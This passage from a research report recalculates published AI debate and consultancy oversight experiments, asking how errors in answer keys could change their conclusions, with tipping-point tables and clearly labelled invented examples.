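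The method groups items by their weak labels. For each group, it takes the classifier's answers and an estimate of how often each possible answer is the correct one, then finds the highest and lowest accuracy that fit both. With yes-or-no answers, if the classifier says yes to a share *s* of a group and yes is the correct answer for a share *t*, its accuracy in that group is between |*s* + *t* − 1| and 1 − |*s* − *t*|. The overall limits are averages of the group limits, weighted by group size.

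Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 200 answers, and a panel of AI models has also voted on each one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Answers | Judge accepts | Actually right | Range for the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that the whole panel approves | 90 | 95 | 85% to 95% |
| 100 that the whole panel rejects | 20 | 10 | 70% to 90% |
| All 200, using the two groups | 110 | 105 | 77.5% to 92.5% |
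| All 200, ignoring the groups | 110 | 105 | 7.5% to 97.5% |

The judge accepts most answers in a group where most are right and rejects most in a group where most are wrong, which rules out very low accuracy. If the only weak label is the answer key and its error rates are known, the method gives the same range as before, from *a* − ε to *a* + ε.

The range is narrow when the weak labels are informative. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on a classifier of YouTube spam comments. Adding five good labels to three from a language model narrowed the range considerably, while adding labels unrelated to the truth did not. On a news-sorting task with four categories, the range was still wide, from 42% to 90%, and the classifier's measured accuracy was 76%.

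The method makes no assumption about how the judge's mistakes relate to those in the weak labels, but it needs the figures in the "actually right" column. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate these with a label model, which infers the hidden true answers from the weak labels and, in their experiments, the known share of each true answer. Like the latent-class models discussed earlier, a label model can go wrong if several labelers make the same mistakes. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that small errors in the label model cause only small errors in the bounds. However, a panel of AI models that share a misconception could cause large ones.

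An experimenter can avoid the label model by having experts check a random sample from each group, but the estimates will be imprecise. If the checks show only that 90% to 98% of the first group and 5% to 18% of the second are right, the range for the judge's accuracy widens from 77.5–92.5% to 71–99% (computed here).

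## Published oversight experiments recalculated

The published scores for the experiments below do not allow for answer-key errors, so this report calculates all the bounds and tipping points from the published figures.

### Human debate and consultancy

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, using an early version of GPT-4 for the AI debaters. It is still the best experiment to recalculate, because the researchers published the number of sessions, tagged the causes of the judges' mistakes and asked the debaters whether the answer key was right.

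Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Debaters and consultants had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations. The 19 participants were mostly students from New York University's debate team and members of the research team. After each turn, the judge gave a probability for each of the two answers and decided whether to continue or stop.

The paper gives accuracy as rounded percentages, but the number of correct verdicts can be reconstructed. The percentages in its table of mistakes are all multiples of 1/24 for debate and 1/25 for consultancy, so judges made 24 mistakes in debate and 25 in consultancy. For AI debaters and AI consultants, only one number of correct verdicts fits each reported percentage.

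| Protocol | Sessions | Judge matched the key (reconstructed) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 (84.4%) | 24 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 (74.0%) | 25 |
| AI debate | 87 | 68 (78.2%) | 19 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 61 (80.3%) | 15 |

The first two rows also reproduce the published *p*-value of 0.04 if the test omits the continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples. With the correction, the *p*-value is 0.06.

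Recoding one verdict is enough to remove statistical significance. The *p*-value rises from 0.043 to 0.059 if one of the 130 successful debates was really a mistake, and to 0.066 if one of the 25 consultancy mistakes was really a success. A wrong key could easily affect more than one verdict, because the experiment reused some questions, averaging about 1.5 sessions per question in each arm.

The sign of the difference is harder to overturn. Debate leads by 10.5 points, so the tipping point is a 5.2% key error rate if the rate is the same in both arms. At that rate, the lead would disappear if judges had matched a wrong key in eight debates and rejected a wrong key in five consultancies, giving both protocols a true accuracy of 79.2%. With about 1.5 sessions per question, as few as nine wrong keys could produce those 13 sessions. If all the key errors could fall in one arm, the lead would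 also disappear if judges had rejected a wrong key in about ten consultancies. That is only 4% of the 250 sessions, but more than 10% of the consultancies, and none of the debates, would need to have a wrong key.

### What the debaters thought of the key

After each session, the debaters, who knew the full story, rated the marked answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). They gave it a 3 (both answers equally defensible) 10% of the time, a 2 about 1% of the time and a 1 about 2% of the time. Michael and colleagues counted each 3 as a 50% chance of a wrong key and estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. This implies a key error rate of about 7.5%, which is above the tipping point.

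At that rate, the true difference could be from −4.5 to 25.5 points. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to −13 to 34 points, even if every session counts as independent. The experiment therefore can't show that debate is better without some assumption about how the judges behaved when the key was wrong.

The assumption can be weak, because with 7.5% of the key wrong, the agreement gap would have to reach about 0.70 to erase the lead. The gap would be about that large if, for example, judges matched the wrong key in 10 of 12 debates but only 1 of 7 consultancies. The same kinds of people judged both protocols with the same instructions, so it is hard to see why the gap would be so large.

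Counting each 3 as half a wrong key is also rather crude, because at most one protocol can be denied credit on a question with two defensible answers. Suppose that 3% of the keys are wrong and another 10% of the questions have two defensible answers. The true difference then lies between −5.5 and 26.5 points, a slightly wider range than before. The ambiguous questions can't erase the lead by themselves, because they make up 10% of the sessions and the lead is 10.5 points. For both kinds of question together to erase it, the probability of matching the key would have to be about 0.65 higher for judges in debate on each kind.

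If only the answers rated 1 or 2 count as errors, the key error rate is 3% and the true difference is between 4.5 and 16.5 points, so debate still leads in the worst case. The conclusion therefore depends on how the analyst classifies the questions the debaters found arguable.

### What the error tags add

The researchers attributed about three of the judges' mistakes in debate and one in consultancy to bad questions. Counting those four judgments as correct raises accuracy to 86.4% for debate and 75.0% for consultancy, and widens debate's lead to 11.4 points (*p* = 0.02). But this recalculation only corrects judgments that were marked wrong, so the new scores aren't necessarily better estimates of true accuracy.

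The tags are more informative about the difference. If the key is wrong equally often in both arms, the true difference estimated from the tags is 12.3 points, about 2 points above the measured one. The estimate is the same whether the key error rate is 3% or 7.5%, because the correction depends only on how often judges rejected a wrong key, and all of those rejections were recorded as mistakes.

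If the tags are complete and the error rates are equal, key errors can't have created debate's lead. For the lead to disappear, at least seven of the 25 consultancy mistakes would have to involve a wrong key, instead of one. The researchers could have missed subtler faults, since they were looking for false premises and plainly wrong answers. They separately tagged two debates as hinging on slight differences in meaning, and one debate and two consultancies as having an answer that was only implicit in the story. If all of these are also counted as bad questions, the true difference is about 12 points.

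This is better evidence for debate than the worst-case range suggests, but it rests on very few sessions and leaves the two accuracies uncertain. If 7.5% of the keys are wrong and the tags are complete, judges matched about 74% of the wrong keys in debate and 86% in consultancy, so true accuracy is 80.8% in debate and 68.5% in consultancy. If the key errors are instead independent, true accuracy is 90.5% in debate and 78.2% in consultancy. Debate leads by 12.3 points in both cases.

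### What the judges were trying to do

The judges' task was to pick the answer that the question writer had marked, so errors in the answer key don't affect the 84% score as a measure of that skill. Key errors matter only if a reader takes 84% as the rate at which judges picked the true answer.

In one published transcript, the judge's verdict was counted as correct although neither answer option was right. The question asks for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story called "Rx", and the options are "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". In the story, they represent medicine and surgery. One debater pointed this out immediately, then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. The judge gave a 60% probability to "Unknown", which was the answer in the key. The error tags can't reveal cases like this because they cover only the judges' mistakes.

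The best judges may have been especially good at predicting the key. The top two matched it in all 36 debates they judged. If 7.5% of the keys were wrong, a random set of 36 debates would include nearly three wrong keys on average, and the chance of including none would be about 6%. Either these judges were lucky enough to get only questions with correct keys, or they matched some wrong keys, or the error rate is lower than the debaters' ratings suggest. Luck is more likely than the 6% figure implies, because these two judges were singled out for their high scores.

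The researchers also released data from the experiment. Some questions appeared under more than one protocol, and comparing the protocols on each of those questions could give a narrower range.

### Could key errors hide a benefit with AI debaters?

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, and Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. For a null result, the opposite question is how much answer-key error could hide a real benefit.

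Debate trails consultancy by 2.1 points, so a true benefit of 10 points would require key errors to have distorted the difference by 12.1 points. This is possible only if at least 6.1% of the keys are wrong. If 7.5% were wrong, judges would have to agree with wrong keys 81 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy. For example, they might have rejected the wrong key in all six debates that had one and accepted it in five of the six consultancies that had one.

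That is an extreme pattern, and sampling error is a simpler explanation. The ordinary 95% interval for the difference is about −15 to 10 points, so a 10-point benefit just fits the data even if the key is perfect. Michael and colleagues suggest other reasons for the null result. The AI debaters used fewer quotations and often repeated them, and the AI consultants were bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

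The negative sign itself means very little. A key error rate of just over 1% could reverse it.

### Questions filtered for agreement

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used questions from the same collection of stories, but with AI debaters and stricter filters. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, and AI judges scored 76% and 54%. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Debate's lead was significant both when judges only read a transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could question the AI systems (*p* = 0.048).

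Both protocols used the same 47 questions, so each question is worth about 2.1 points and a 10-point lead is 4.7 questions. Correcting one wrong answer key can lower the lead by up to two questions, so correcting three could reverse it. The tipping point for a 10-point lead is 5% of keys being wrong, regardless of the number of questions.

The design of the consultancy arm makes this worst case unlikely. The researchers calculated accuracy separately for consultants who defended the marked answer and consultants who defended the other one, then averaged the two. If judges always choose the marked answer when the consultant defends it, the consultancy score on a question can't fall below 50%. Debate can then lead by at most half a question, and correcting a wrong key lowers the lead by at most one question instead of two. Overturning the result would take five wrong keys, and the tipping point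 would rise to 10%. The assumption is only roughly true because judges sometimes reject a consultant who defends the marked answer, but the paper reports that judges did about as well with such consultants as with debate.

With AI judges, debate leads consultancy by 22 points, and the general tipping point is 11%. Their consultancy score of 54% is close to the 50% a judge would get by believing every consultant. That judge would score 50% regardless of key errors, because each consultant argues for both answers equally often. Key errors could then distort only the debate score, and the tipping point would be close to 22%. Debate also beat consultancy with each of the AI judges tested on a larger set of 400 questions, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual items.

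There is some evidence about how accurate the answer key is. The researchers required unanimous agreement among annotators with unlimited time, and kept only questions that all of them considered answerable and unambiguous. They also read every question used with human judges and removed those that made no sense with two options, such as ones with "all of the above" as an answer. When they pooled the human judges' debate verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, the pooled verdict matched the key on 95% to 98% of questions. If the pooled judges and the key err independently, the key is wrong on at most 2% to 5% of questions. If it were wrong on one of the 47 questions, debate's lead with human judges would be at least 5.7 points.

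But the lower figure isn't safe to rely on, because an ambiguous story could have misled the debaters as well as the people who set the key. The questions used by Michael and colleagues had also passed a unanimous check, but debaters who knew the stories still had doubts about many of them. An AI judge that could read the whole story matched the key 92.5% of the time. If the judge's errors were independent of the key's, this gives a looser upper bound of 7.5% on the key's error rate.

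The paper's error analysis doesn't settle the matter because its list of causes has no category for a faulty question. The analysis covers all 161 mistakes by human judges. The closest category is an answer that requires large inferences beyond the text, which the researchers found in 14% of debate mistakes and 4% of consultancy mistakes. Those cases make up about 1.7% of all debate verdicts and 0.9% of all consultancy verdicts. Even if the answer key was wrong in every one of them, correcting it would slightly increase debate's lead.

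### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptical of vaccines and masks. They judged whether claims were true or false, before and after hearing from two AI advisors (debate) or one (consultancy). Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, with 448 sessions in each arm.

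These percentages correspond to 314 and 269 correct verdicts. The difference would no longer be significant in a simple test that treats the sessions as independent if 17 debate verdicts scored as correct, or 1.9% of all sessions, were actually wrong. The difference would change sign at an answer-key error rate of 5.0%, or about six of the 121 claims if judges saw each claim equally often.

Debate's lead was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 among skeptics, so the tipping points are 7.6% and 2.4%. Debate also raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 points over their first answers. The published tables imply that 74 verdicts moved toward the key and 43 moved away, a net gain of 31. If 16 of the 74 moved toward a wrong key, the gain would disappear, which gives a tipping point of 3.5%. The finding that consultancy made judges slightly less accurate is much less robust, because it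 rests on a net loss of six correct verdicts. Three wrong keys among the verdicts that moved away from the key would erase it.

The answer key comes from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts checked claims against scientific articles. The researchers then used GPT-4o and a manual review to select claims that were verifiable, plausible when false and unlikely to become outdated. The paper reports no error rate for the labels on the selected claims. Some of these claims look hard to settle with one article, such as the claims that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure and that people who spread the virus without symptoms play only a minor role. Requiring false claims to be plausible may also have kept some with doubtful labels.

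The web sources used in the experiment could also have made judges repeat the key's mistakes. The researchers gave the AI advisors factual sources to cite for the version marked true and misinformation sources for the version marked false. If a label was wrong, the evidence judges heard could have favored the wrong answer. This would raise the wrong-key agreement rate under both protocols, but it would affect the comparison between them only if the sources were more persuasive under one protocol than the other.

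Apart from key errors, better judges and more practice could explain some of debate's lead. The researchers chose 51 people for the debate phase from those who had already completed the consultancy phase, favoring those who engaged thoughtfully and reasoned clearly. The consultants defended the correct position in only 218 of the 448 sessions. Giving equal weight to consultants defending correct and incorrect positions, as in the experiment with 47 questions, lowers debate's lead to 9.4 points and the tipping point to 4.7%.

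### Four-option questions

All of these experiments gave judges two answers to choose from. Bowman and colleagues (2022) instead used four-option questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. Non-experts who had help from an unreliable AI chat assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* used the MMLU-Redux audit to estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error. This figure includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers, so the rate of wrong keys is probably lower. If at most 6.5% of keys are wrong, a measured gain of more than 13 points on a representative sample of MMLU would still be a gain after the keys were corrected, whichever ones were wrong, but a smaller gain might not be.

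The worst case is less plausible when questions have four options. Suppose assisted people score 10 points higher than unassisted people, and 6.5% of the keys are wrong. Even if the assisted group matched every wrong key, correcting the keys would erase the gain only if the unassisted group matched none of them and answered 54% of those questions correctly. People who struggle with the questions in general are unlikely to do so well on the ones the question writer got wrong.

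The comparison with the assistant alone may be biased for a different reason. MMLU has been public for years, so a model may have seen the answer keys during training. If it learned incorrect answers from them, its score would be too high, and the experiment would understate how much people added. Error rates also vary by subject. MMLU-Redux found errors in more than half of the virology questions it examined, so an experiment that relies heavily on a few subjects needs its own estimate of the error rate.

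### Results reported in macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) avoided human answer keys. Their judges decided whether a stronger model's answer was right, on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. To count as correct, a program had to pass a set of tests, and a puzzle solution had to match a hidden grid exactly. Language models wrote the CodeContests+ tests, which let through fewer faulty programs than the original tests did.

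These procedures remove many sources of error, but not all. Tests can miss bugs, and they can also require something that the problem never specified. Elasky and colleagues built BCB+, a corrected version of another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, after debate transcripts revealed mismatches between its tests and written specifications. The transcripts are direct evidence that AI critics can notice errors in a key. A puzzle's key is probably safer, though it could still be wrong if the examples fit more than one rule.

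Debate improved macro-F1 by between 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, although one of those gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Of the other two pairings, macro-F1 rose by 1.4 points in one and fell by 0.2 points in the other. Macro-F1 is not the share of verdicts that are correct, so halving these figures doesn't give a tipping point. The invented example below has 1,000 answers, of which the key marks 740 right and 260 wrong.

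| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right, judge accepts | 700 | 700 |
| Marked right, judge rejects | 40 | 40 |
| Marked wrong, judge accepts | 130 | 105 |
| Marked wrong, judge rejects | 130 | 155 |
| **Accuracy** | **83.0%** | **85.5%** |
| **Macro-F1** | **74.8** | **79.4** |

The debate and consultancy judges differ on only 25 answers, assuming that they agree on all the others. These 25 verdicts give debate a lead of 2.5 points in accuracy and 4.6 points in macro-F1. If the key is wrong about 13 of these answers, the debate judge rejected 13 right answers that the consultancy judge accepted. Consultancy then leads in accuracy by one verdict, but debate still leads by 0.8 points in macro-F1. Reversing the macro-F1 result takes 16 such errors.

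Answer-key errors on answers where the judges agree can also affect a comparison of F1 scores. If both judges accepted 30 buggy programs that had passed the tests, the difference in accuracy would stay at 2.5 points. Both macro-F1 scores would fall by about three points, and debate's F1 lead would shrink from 4.6 to 4.4 points. The change can be larger when one kind of answer is rare.

To bound a difference in macro-F1, an analyst therefore needs the number of answers in every combination of key label, consultancy verdict and debate verdict. The analyst can then switch answers from one key label to the other in every way the assumed error rate allows, and recalculate both scores each time. Elasky and colleagues compared protocols on the same questions, so their records should contain these counts.

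They also report that an earlier study by Kenton and colleagues found weak or null effects when judges could see all the relevant information. Answer-key errors can easily reverse such small effects, and a null effect could hide a benefit, as in the experiment with GPT-4 debaters.

### Tipping points compared

Debate led by about 10 points in each of the three human-judge experiments where it did better, so the general tipping point is about 5%. The available evidence doesn't show that the answer-key error rate was safely below 5% in any of them. The tipping points in the table assume the worst possible pattern of errors, but for the human debates in the first row, the error tags suggest that the actual pattern was much more favorable to debate.

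| Comparison | Measured difference | Sign tipping point | Best evidence on key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate and consultancy (Michael and colleagues) | 10.5 points | 5.2% | About 7.5% from debaters' ratings, or 3% without the arguable questions |
| AI debate and consultancy (Michael and colleagues) | −2.1 points | 1.1%; hiding a 10-point benefit takes 6.1% | Same ratings |
| Human judges (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*) | 10 points | 5%, or about 10% if judges match the key whenever the consultant defends it | At most 2% to 5% if pooled judges and key err independently |
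| AI judges (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*) | 22 points | 11%, or close to 22% if judges believe every consultant | Similar filters; at most 7.5% if an AI reader and the key err independently |
| COVID-19 claims (*AI Debate Aids Assessment*) | 10.0 points | 5.0% | Expert labels, with no published error rate for the selected claims |
| Assisted and unassisted answers on MMLU (Bowman and colleagues) | Depends on the comparison | Half the measured difference | About 6.5% of questions faulty in MMLU-Redux |
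| Code and puzzles (Elasky and colleagues) | −0.2 to 15.7 points of macro-F1 | Requires the full counts | Program tests and exact matching, with no published error rate |
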